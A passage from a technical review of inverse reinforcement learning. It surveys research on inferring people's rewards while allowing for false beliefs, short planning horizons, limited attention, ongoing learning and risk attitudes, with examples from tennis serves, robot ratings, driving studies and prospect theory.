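| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 58.4% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 71.5% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

If Nadal plans for the whole game, his serves imply that he greatly underestimates his chances against Federer. If he plans only for the current point, they imply that his estimate is about right overall and that he is wrong only about how the serve directions compare. So even when the reward is fixed, inferring his beliefs requires an assumption about how he plans.

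The data do provide some evidence about what the players plan for, because very pessimistic beliefs fit the outcomes badly. Anderson and colleagues compared models using a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Planning for the point scored best in four of ten pairs of players, planning for the serve in three and planning for the game in one. In the other two pairs, a model with no assumption about planning scored best.

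Anderson and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, more than poor planning, cause servers' mistakes. Nadal's actual strategy gives him a 71% chance of winning a service game against Djokovic. With accurate beliefs, the best strategy would raise this to 92%, and so would planning only for the current point. Failing to plan beyond the current point therefore explains almost none of the shortfall.

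The rest of the shortfall could have other causes. The 92% figure depends on Djokovic not adapting to the new strategy, and Anderson and colleagues expect that he eventually would. A server who knew the odds perfectly might keep varying direction to stay unpredictable. Players may also care about things besides winning, such as hitting a spectacular serve. Because the model fixes the reward, it would represent that preference as a false belief, the reverse of the error at the drinks machine.

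Researchers also disagree about whether the mistakes exist. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates closely matched the theory of optimal play, in which every direction a server uses is equally likely to win the point. If they are right, there is little for false beliefs to explain.

Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier studies missed muscle memory, the influence of recent serve directions on the next serve. They find unequal chances of winning the point in nine of their ten pairs when they allow for it, but in only two when they leave it out. The case for large mistakes therefore depends on muscle memory, yet in eight of the ten pairs they could not show that it affects the outcomes of serves.

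Asking players what they think can give misleading answers. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players named targets that were more aggressive than the best ones for them. Their serves were centred further inside the court, much closer to the best targets. A researcher who relied on the stated targets would have overestimated the players' mistakes. Studies that use reported beliefs, such as the one on bed nets, face a similar risk if people don't act on what they report.

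### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Methods that assume rational expectations fix the beliefs and infer the reward, while the lander and tennis studies fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Some methods try to infer both from the same data. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, if nothing else constrains the answer, an algorithm can make an expert's actions look sensible either by raising the rewards they lead to or by modelling the expert as too optimistic about where they lead. The algorithm then can't distinguish a truly high reward from false optimism about the dynamics.

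In their grid simulation, Reddy and colleagues adapted SERD to infer the reward and the false beliefs together. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. They relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result on how hard it is to infer rationality and rewards together.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, had more success with GeReL, a method that learns from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for doing the right thing.

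GeReL assumes that the person works out what the robot should do, given their own reward function and their beliefs about the robot, and compares this with what it did. For a sequence of n actions, the expected rating is

highest rating × [ P(a₁ | s₁) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ) ]^(1/n)

where each P is the probability of the robot's action under the policy the person would expect. The method looks for rewards and beliefs that together explain the ratings, starting from a prior over each.

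Gong and Zhang simulated a person rating a robot in a grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The person either had "up" and "down" reversed or had all four directions mixed up. The table compares GeReL with a version of SERD adapted to ratings and with two methods that assume the person's beliefs are true. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error, all directions mixed up |
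|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| SERD, adapted | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs assumed true | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard IRL | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

GeReL recovered the beliefs almost exactly and roughly halved the reward error. The methods that assumed true beliefs inferred close to the opposite of what the person wanted. Someone who wants the robot to reach a top corner but has "up" and "down" reversed will expect it to choose "down", much as someone with accurate beliefs would if they wanted it to reach the bottom corner.

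Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out their approach, because the theorem concerns an unknown planning process, while GeReL assumes a particular process and leaves only the rewards and beliefs unknown. This assumption excludes the planner that ignores rewards, but the drinks machine shows that opposite preferences can still fit the same choices. Gong and Zhang accept that the answer isn't unique and that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes the problem worse. They know of no solution except to build in assumptions, for example through the priors. GeReL's success in the simulations therefore doesn't mean that ratings alone can separate rewards from beliefs.

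They also tested GeReL on real people, who rated a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot could stay dry by using an umbrella, but it might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a more machine-like mobile robot, with 12 valid responses in each group. Gong and Zhang had decided that the humanoid would spill less often when using the umbrella. Before rating anything, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

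| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

The robots' appearance had led people to expect more spills from the humanoid, the opposite of what Gong and Zhang had decided. GeReL correctly inferred from the ratings that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were true concluded that they cared more about keeping the mobile robot dry. This is probably because people who expect spills are wary of the umbrella, and a researcher who thinks spills are rare will take that wariness to mean they don't mind if the robot gets wet.

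This is one of the few tests in which researchers inferred both a belief and a preference from real people and could check both. But they checked only which robot scored higher on each question, not by how much, and they relied on participants' own reports of what they believed and wanted.

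## Inferring short planning horizons and limited attention

People can make mistakes even when all their beliefs are true. A chess player who knows the rules may still walk into a trap four moves deep, because thinking ahead takes effort and people stop early. Researchers call this myopia, and Shah and colleagues list it alongside risk aversion as a typical systematic bias. An observer who assumes people plan all the way ahead can mistake myopia for indifference to later outcomes.

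### Rewards beyond the horizon

Leaving out the discount factor, a planner that looks n steps ahead values an action at

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ max Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′) ], with Q₀ = 0

If n = 1, only the immediate reward counts. If n covers the whole task, the planner is optimal.

Suppose a hiker reaches a fork. The left path ends at a bench two steps away, with a reward of 1, and the right path ends at a viewpoint five steps away. A hiker who plans only three steps ahead (n = 3) turns left however good the viewpoint is. An observer who assumes the hiker plans all the way to the end of each path will infer that the viewpoint is worth less than 1 to this hiker, when it might be worth 10.

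Hyperbolic discounting only shrinks distant rewards, so a good enough viewpoint would still attract a discounter. A short planning horizon leaves out rewards beyond it altogether. An observer who knows that n = 3 therefore avoids a wrong inference about the viewpoint's value, but learns nothing about that value from the left turn.

To learn more, the observer has to watch the hiker start from different places. A hiker who heads for the viewpoint from three steps away but never from four might have n = 3, or might plan perfectly but find walking tiring. Putting a large prize at the viewpoint would distinguish the two, because only the perfect planner would walk further for it.

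### Chocolate or champagne

Owain Evans and Noah Goodman modelled myopic planners in a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes these planners as giving zero reward to everything beyond a time horizon. Evans later included such planners in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook written with Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. It adds a sixth component, the horizon C, to the five that Evans and colleagues used to describe the people walking to lunch, and Bayesian inference then works as before.

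In the textbook's example, someone repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The person values champagne at 20 and thinks there is a 30% chance that the second option gives it. The researcher sees them choose the first option and wants to know how much they like chocolate.

Trying the unknown option has a lasting benefit, because a person who finds champagne can keep choosing it. Someone who looks C choices ahead and makes no random errors therefore takes the chocolate only if its value is above 60C/(3C + 7).

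| Choices the person looks ahead | Lowest value of chocolate that explains the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 16.2 |

With ten choices to come, a researcher who assumes complete planning infers that the person likes chocolate nearly as much as champagne. But if the person considers only the current choice, they may like chocolate less than half as much as champagne. Under the textbook's priors, the average inferred value of chocolate is about 20 if the researcher assumes complete planning and about 15 if they allow for myopia.

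This kind of choice can't separate the reward from the horizon, both of which are unknown here. A person with C = 1 who values chocolate at 7 and a complete planner who values it at 17 will both take chocolate every time, however many choices remain. A one-off choice between chocolate and a 50% chance of champagne would help, because looking ahead makes no difference to it. The gamble is worth 10 on average, so the person with C = 1 would take it and the complete planner would choose chocolate, assuming neither likes or dislikes risk itself.

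The textbook also assumes that the researcher knows what the person believes. A complete planner who values chocolate at 7 would also avoid the unknown option if they thought the chance of champagne was below about 5%. The choice is invented, so the example illustrates how the inference works but doesn't test it on people.

### Plans from an interrupted search

A strict horizon is a poor model of how people plan long tasks in which the only reward comes at the end. Until the reward is within the horizon, every action looks equally good and the planner acts at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a person who stops searching before the plan is complete and starts carrying out the part they have. The person plans again when that part runs out or something unexpected happens.

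The search considers possible future states one at a time. It is more likely to continue from a state that looks close to the goal and cheap to reach:

P(continue from s) ∝ exp( −[cost of reaching s + estimated distance from s to the goal] / γ )

Here γ sets how random the search is. The estimated distance keeps even a short search going roughly in the right direction. The number of states a person considers before stopping is random, with an average of about 38 in the main experiments.

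This kind of person can make a mistake that permanently keeps them from their goal. In one of the paper's mazes, each key opens one door and then disappears. Someone who wants the blue gem uses their only key on the nearest door, not realising they needed to collect two other keys first. They never get the gem, but their attempt still shows which gem they wanted.

To infer the goal, the algorithm keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, it extends the plans and gives more weight to guesses that match those actions. Because it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance, its initial computation in the gem mazes took about 3 seconds, compared with 3,326 seconds for standard Bayesian IRL.

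Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with those of eight people who watched ten journeys through the mazes. Its goal probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational model. The difference was clear when someone turned back to fetch a key they had missed. The Boltzmann model treated this as a plausible slip and continued to favour the wrong gem. But the researchers fixed the Boltzmann model's α at 1, and a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

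They also tested whether the algorithm could identify the goals of real people, using 30 recordings from each of five volunteers. Three-quarters of the way through a recording, the algorithm's top guess was right 79% of the time in the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task with five possible goals, in which people stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. Both results are well above chance. They measure whether the algorithm finds a person's actual goal, which agreement with human judges does not.

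The evidence that modelling interrupted search improves accuracy is weaker. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a Boltzmann model on simulated journeys. It was given the recorded journeys in advance and used them to decide where to concentrate its computation. Three-quarters of the way through, this model identified the right goal more often than their interrupted-search model in all four tasks, for example 80% of the time against 74% in the gem mazes. It cannot be used on a journey still in progress, but its accuracy suggests that the main advantage of modelling interrupted search is speed.

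The algorithm infers the goal and the current plan, but the researchers set in advance how much people typically search. When the simulated people considered only about eight states on average and the algorithm still assumed 38, its accuracy in the gem mazes fell from 73% to 53%. Part of this fall may reflect how erratic such people are. The algorithm also considers only a short list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this limit by using the observed situation to propose goals. For example, an "i" stacked on an "n" suggests that the person may be spelling "pink".

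### Inferring how long someone thinks

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much thinking an agent does from its behaviour. In their example, a person prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, and the person chooses the blue one. A person who can do only a limited amount of thinking would choose differently in the two mazes, but a Boltzmann-rational planner would choose the same way in both, because its choices depend only on the true value of each option.

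The method represents a person's choices as a mixture over possible budgets b:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | group) × P(a | s, R, b)

Each group of people, such as chess players of similar strength, has its own distribution of budgets. The researchers fit these distributions and the rewards together. The calculation is practical for planning methods that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any time. To find what a person would do after 20 steps of thinking, the computer computes the answers for 1 to 19 steps anyway, so testing every budget takes only as much computation as testing the largest.

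Jacob and colleagues tested the method on one simulated task and two human tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the method and for an alternative model. The alternative is a Boltzmann model in the first three rows and, for chess, a fixed-length search that varies how much players rely on intuition.

| Task | Predicted | Alternative | Inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
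| Simulated mazes | Next move | 20 | 44 |
| Colour naming, grouped by skill | Intended colour | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour naming, grouped by difficulty | Intended colour | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Next move | 43.8 | 44.2 |

Only the maze task left both the rewards and the budgets unknown. Five simulated people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. Jacob and colleagues gave the method the exact form of the simulated planner, and it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards, though some errors were unavoidable because the simulated people chose partly at random. They don't report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, so the experiment shows that a researcher can learn the budgets while the rewards are unknown, but not that the method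 also recovers the rewards.

In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will understand the words. The data come from 948 games between real people and record which colour the speaker meant, so the inferences could be checked against it. A model with no such reasoning was already right 83.3% of the time, so budgets hardly helped. The inferred budgets did differ between players in a plausible way. The least successful pairs seemed to use words literally, while better pairs seemed to sometimes consider how the listener would interpret them.

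For chess, the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win and learned the value of positions from about six million moves before fitting any budgets. The improvement of 0.4 percentage points is about the size of the sampling error expected from roughly 12,000 test moves. The budgets are more convincing because they were larger for stronger players and for games that allowed more time, as one would expect if they measured thinking.

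### What a driver fails to notice

Planning also takes less effort if a person considers fewer things. A driver overtaking a car can safely ignore another parked on the far side of the road, but ignoring a patch of ice may cause a crash. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) try to infer from a driver's route what the driver tends to overlook.

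Their driver begins by selecting a set of objects C to pay attention to, and then plans optimally as if nothing else existed. The probability of selecting a set is

P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C) )

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually get by planning with only the objects in C in mind. The next term subtracts 1 for each object, as a penalty for the attention it takes. In the sum, nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a higher λ for ice than someone from southern California.

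The researchers gave the method the true reward function, so it inferred only the λs. In a small grid world, drivers earned 100 for reaching a goal, lost 100 for hitting a parked car and lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice made them slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice (λ = −10) crossed a patch where slipping was fairly harmless but avoided one near parked cars. A driver with λ = −100 crossed both.

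Across 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 journeys each, the method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The formula explains why. With everything else fixed, the log-odds of noticing an object are

reward gained by noticing it − 1 + λ

A bias is hard to infer when the stakes are high enough to override it. For example, if overlooking a parked car would reduce the driver's reward by 100, the log-odds of noticing it are 99 + λ. The λs in the experiment ranged from −50 to 50, so the driver would practically always notice the car, and the value of λ would hardly affect the route.

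The same formula suggests that inferring the reward as well would be difficult, because the gain from noticing an object depends on the reward function and is added to λ. A driver who avoids cones might care a lot about not hitting them, or might just have a habit of looking out for them. Only the route the driver takes after noticing the cones could distinguish these explanations. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

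One experiment tested whether standard IRL could explain an inattentive driver by changing the reward. It kept the true rewards and let IRL add a bonus for driving on ice, along with adjustable noise and discounting. The best-fitting model was too erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The inattentive driver had crossed two patches between cones about equally often, while the model used the nearer patch and mostly avoided the other. This shows that a simple bonus for ice can't reproduce the behaviour of a driver who doesn't see it. A reward function with a separate number for every action in every square could have fitted much better.

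The method also worked in a realistic driving simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. From about 12 minutes of driving, it inferred which kinds of vehicles a driver tended to notice, such as approaching ones. But the 215 drivers were simulated, because the recordings didn't include the human drivers' actions. The method hasn't been tried on real drivers, whose attention would also shift during a journey instead of staying fixed from the start.

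Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) did something similar for memory in *More than Irrational*. They used fewer than 100 steps of navigation to infer how quickly a simulated person forgets, and they too did not have to infer an unknown reward function.

### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's way of planning stays the same while the researcher watches. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. Their early choices reflect that they are still learning what they like, but a standard IRL method would treat those choices as preferences.

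Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer when a person learns by seeing the reward after each action but the observer sees only the actions. The paper proves results under two assumptions about how the person learns and contains no experiments.

One assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose by not always taking the best action falls towards zero. The observer can then guess that the person's last action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most f(T) over T choices, an observer who acts on these guesses loses at most f(T) + 1. For example, if the person loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101.

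This reveals only the person's favourite. Someone who watches thrillers every night might dislike all other films or like every genre equally, and would have no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the full reward function under this assumption. If the service ran out of thrillers, the observer wouldn't know what to recommend.

The alternative is to assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational according to their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate converges to the truth. Such a person keeps picking every option occasionally, so the observer can count how often they choose each one and convert the proportions into rewards with the Boltzmann formula. The early choices distort the count, but their share shrinks over time.

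For example, suppose someone values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies, with α = 1, but chooses between them at random for the first 100 films because they don't yet know their preference. From then on, they choose thrillers 73% of the time. On average, the observer's estimate of the difference in value would be about 0.47 after 200 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

If the person learns fast enough, the guaranteed error per choice shrinks roughly as 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses. It also requires the observer to know α and to fix the sum of the rewards, since choices reveal only the differences between rewards. In tasks with several states, the observer recovers the long-run values Q and must fix their sum separately in each state.

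The reward and the course of learning are both unknown here, but the researchers assume an end point for the learning. A person who stays myopic may never reach it. Suppose the second option in the textbook's example actually gives champagne. Someone who values chocolate at 7 and looks only one choice ahead will never try that option, so they miss out on 13 every time and never correct their estimate. This violates both assumptions, and an observer who relied on the no-regret assumption would conclude that chocolate was the person's favourite.

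## Inferring attitudes to risk

A one-off gamble can distinguish a myopic person from a complete planner only if neither of them cares about risk itself, and most people do. Suppose someone takes 40 for sure over an even chance of 100 or nothing, which pays 50 on average. Standard IRL assumes that people maximise expected reward, so it has to explain this choice through the reward function. For example, if the reward is the square root of the amount, the sure 40 has a reward of 6.3 and the gamble has an expected reward of 5.

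The planner can explain the choice just as well. The reward might be proportional to the amount, and the person might treat a 50% chance as less than 40%. Or the person might judge each option by the average of its worst half of outcomes, which is 40 for the sure thing and 0 for the gamble.

If getting nothing has a reward of 0, the first two explanations combine into one condition. The person takes the 40 whenever

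R(40) / R(100) > w(50%)

where w(50%) is how likely a 50% chance feels. A more curved reward function raises the left side and a stronger distortion lowers the right side. The choice shows only that the left side is larger.

More choices help to separate the explanations. In this table, the distortion makes 50% feel like 35% and 10% feel like 20%.

| Explanation | 40 for sure, or an even chance of 100 | The same, with 1,000 added to every outcome | 15 for sure, or a 10% chance of 100 |
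|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root reward | Sure thing | Gamble | Sure thing |
| Distorted probabilities | Sure thing | Sure thing | Gamble |
| Only the worst half counts | Sure thing | Sure thing | Sure thing |

The added 1,000 changes the first person's choice because a square-root curve is nearly straight between 1,000 and 1,100.

This works because there are only three candidates and the researcher knows the amounts. A real person could combine a slightly curved reward with slightly distorted probabilities. A researcher who watches a driver also doesn't know how bad a near miss is for that driver. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) represents a person's risk attitude as a utility function to be learned. It shows that demonstrations only partly identify this function, though watching the person in several environments reduces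 the ambiguity.

### Coherent risk measures

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues model a person's attitude to risk as part of the planner. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and the person picks the action with the lowest number. Two such measures are the expected cost and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total probability. If an action costs 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is 10, its CVaR at the 20% level is 50, and its CVaR at the 10% level is 100.

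Both belong to a family called coherent risk measures, which meet four conditions:

- If one action never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

The second condition rules out the square-root explanation, because adding 1,000 to every outcome changes the choice under that explanation. A researcher who uses these measures therefore has to put any such curve into the cost function.

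A theorem from mathematical finance makes the family usable for inference. Every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in P

where Z is the uncertain cost and P is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. The person acts as if they considered every distribution in P and planned for the worst one. If P contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, they always prepare for the worst case.

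The same formula covers people who dislike not knowing the odds. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People offered $10 for a red ball prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when black pays instead. No reward function explains this if the person has one fixed belief about the second urn, since red and black can't both be less likely than 50%. An envelope can explain it if the person considers every mix from 40% to 60% red and values each bet by its worst case, which makes either bet worth $4 on the second urn and $5 on the first.

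### Narrowing the envelope from choices

Majumdar and colleagues infer the envelope by elimination. They start with every possible distribution and use each observed action to rule some out.

Suppose a driver is following a car that may brake, and the researcher knows the driver's costs. At a gap of x metres, the cost is (10 − x)² if the leader brakes and x² if it doesn't. A driver who plans for a braking probability of q keeps a gap of 10q metres. If the driver keeps 4 metres, the envelope can't include any probability above 40%, because a driver preparing for one would have stayed further back. The envelope may also include lower probabilities, but they don't affect the choice, because braking is the worse outcome at 4 metres and so only the highest braking probability matters. To find the lowest one, the researcher needs a situation in which braking is the better outcome for the driver.

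In a simulated test with three possible outcomes, the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20 observations. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, a longer version of the work, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) prove that the estimate predicts the person's actions exactly, given unlimited observations covering every situation and certain conditions on the shape of the costs. They don't prove that the estimate equals the true envelope.

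The problem is harder when the costs are unknown too. Let the driver give weight c to being too close and 1 − c to falling behind. A gap of 4 metres then means that

[q / (1 − q)] × [c / (1 − c)] = 2/3

This equation fits a driver who prepares for a 40% chance of braking and weighs the two costs equally. It also fits one who uses the true probability, say 30%, and puts a weight of 0.61 on being too close, because only the product matters, as with β and δ.

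Singh and colleagues handle this by treating each product of a probability and a cost weight as a single unknown. The calculation stays as easy as before, and the products are enough to predict behaviour in similar situations. They then recover the probabilities and weights by adding up the products in different ways. The recovery is exact only if the estimates are products of one set of weights and one set of probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't enforce. With 200 observations of a simulated person, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

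In their experiment with real drivers, Majumdar and colleagues instead learned the cost weights from moments without uncertainty. Once the leader has chosen a manoeuvre, the driver knows what it will do for the next second or two, so standard IRL can infer the weights from the driver's reaction. Majumdar and colleagues then used those weights to infer the envelope from how the driver had prepared. The reactions don't directly show how the driver weighs being too close against falling behind, but the driver trades each against the effort of moving the joystick, which provides a common scale. The method therefore assumes that costs add up and that their weights don't change between preparing and reacting.

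### Following an erratic driver

Ten participants each used a joystick to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car began a manoeuvre chosen at random from five, and an on-screen timer counted down to the next one. Some participants dropped back just before each change and then closed the gap again, while others stayed close throughout. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another.

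The risk-sensitive model predicted participants' following distances better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten participants. For the most risk-averse person, it cut the average error from 9.1 to 6.7. But for one participant, it raised the error from 5.6 to 11.6, because the estimated envelope still covered almost every possible distribution. Averaged over all ten people, the error was 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the risk-neutral one. Without that participant, the averages are 5.2 and 6.0.

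Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment in a realistic driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten people. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes, with a probability of 10%. This time they fitted the cost weights and the envelope together, assuming that drivers choose actions by the Boltzmann formula with the risk measure in place of the expected cost. They described the envelope by an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. The model predicted the following distance better for all ten participants, by 3% to 22%.

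The inferred costs depended heavily on the assumed planner for at least one driver, who often braked early to keep a safe distance:

| Weight on | Risk-neutral planner | Risk-sensitive planner |
|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Falling behind | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Driving at a different speed from the leader | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Changing acceleration abruptly | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Being too close matters about seven times as much, relative to falling behind, under the risk-neutral planner. The risk-sensitive model improved distance predictions for this driver by 13%, but the experiment can't show which weights are closer to the driver's real ones.

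The simulator experiment also can't show that the envelopes measure attitudes to risk, because the researchers didn't tell participants how likely each manoeuvre was. The most risk-averse driver stayed about six car lengths back, and that driver's envelope put the probability of braking between roughly 50% and 85%, which excludes the true value of 30%. With CVaR the envelope always includes the true probabilities, so this driver may have believed that the leader braked more often than it did. Telling participants the odds, or asking what they thought the odds were, would help to separate risk aversion from mistaken beliefs.

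### Prospect theory

Coherent risk measures describe a consistent kind of caution. Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes the less consistent ways in which people actually respond to risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give robots a planner based on it, with two distortions:

v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

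w(p) = pᶜ / [pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ]^(1/c)

The first formula makes differences between large amounts feel smaller, and λ above 1 makes losses count more than gains of the same size. The second formula makes small probabilities feel larger and large ones smaller. The person then chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using the distorted values.

In one study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They could stop and pay a late fee, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Even with a 5% chance of the light turning red, most people stopped, although accelerating was better on average. A Boltzmann-rational model can't reproduce this because it never gives the worse of two options a probability above 50%. The prospect-theory model fitted these choices much better. When the chance of red was 95% and stopping was better, the two models did equally well.

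Another study asked 50 people which of two towers of cups they would build with a robot. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most people chose the stable tower, and again only the prospect-theory model could fit this preference.

The fit is weak evidence for prospect theory in particular. Kwon and colleagues compared the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and they acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting. The model could match people's choices only with values different from those Tversky and Kahneman estimated from their own experiments (a = 0.88 and c = 0.61). With those estimates, a 20% chance feels like 26%, so the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, and the model predicts the opposite choice.

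The predictions were still useful. When ten people built towers with a real robot arm, they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that predicted this choice reached for the right cups, and people finished faster than with a robot that predicted they would maximise points. But the researchers had to give the robot the rewards and probabilities, so it learned only how people respond to risk.

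Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also take the rewards as given, but extend prospect theory to sequences of choices. Their simulated person learns the value of each action from experience, and the distortion v applies to surprises:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + step × v( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The expression inside v is the difference between what the person got, including the value of the next state, and what they expected. If bad surprises count twice as much as good ones, the value of an even chance of 100 or nothing settles at 33, where the weighted good and bad surprises cancel out, so this person also takes the sure 40. This adds a fourth explanation to the original three.

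Ratliff and Mazumdar inferred the parameters of v from simulated journeys across a grid and from simulated passengers deciding whether to wait for a cheaper taxi. In the grid, they also tried fitting the wrong kind of distortion. For an agent that followed prospect theory, the predicted action probabilities were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points with the right kind of distortion and 5.4 with an exponential curve. Both fits correctly predicted the agent's most likely route. A model that is wrong about a person's risk attitude can therefore predict their behaviour almost correctly.

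Brain activity may also provide evidence about attitudes to risk. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found that a risk-sensitive learning rule fitted people's choices significantly better than the standard one. Its values also correlated with activity in brain regions where the standard rule's values showed no correlation.

### Learning the rewards as well

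In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit reward weights and prospect-theory parameters together. A simulated user compares pairs of actions by a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action has 50 possible outcomes, which differ in features such as progress towards the goal, distance from people and collisions. When the user followed prospect theory, the joint method chose better actions in new scenes than a method that assumed the user maximised expected reward. When the user did maximise expected reward, the simpler method did better, because the extra parameters made learning less efficient.

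Tung and colleagues suggest that the joint method can separate what a user values from how the user responds to risk. Their test measures only the actions that the learned weights and risk parameters produce together, so it doesn't establish that the method can separate the two. They leave tests on people to future work.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses simulated experts, trained to maximise a CVaR objective in robot-control tasks. Its method inferred a distribution of rewards close to the true one from ten demonstrations, and outperformed a method that assumed risk-neutral experts.

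*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, estimated both how each participant distorted probabilities and how much they disliked physical effort. This is joint inference on a small scale, with effort as the only unknown part of the reward. It is easier than the driving problem because the researchers set the other gains and losses and could express the dislike of effort in the same units.

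### Mistake or preference

Kwon and colleagues call choosing the stable tower a cognitive bias. If points are all that matter, it is a mistake, but a very small one that loses 1 point in 21. It isn't a mistake if the person thinks the unstable tower will stand less than 19% of the time instead of 20%. People had to judge this chance from five videos, one of which showed a success.

Anyone who regards distorted probabilities as an error can try to correct them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) proposes applying the inverse of the prospect-theory formula to a computer's predictions before showing them to people, so that the distortion cancels out. With the paper's illustrative value of c = 0.71, an exact correction would display a 50% chance as 56% and a 5% chance as about 1.6%. This might improve decisions, but the displayed numbers would be false. The correction would also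 create an error for someone who doesn't distort probabilities, or who worries about rare disasters for good reason.

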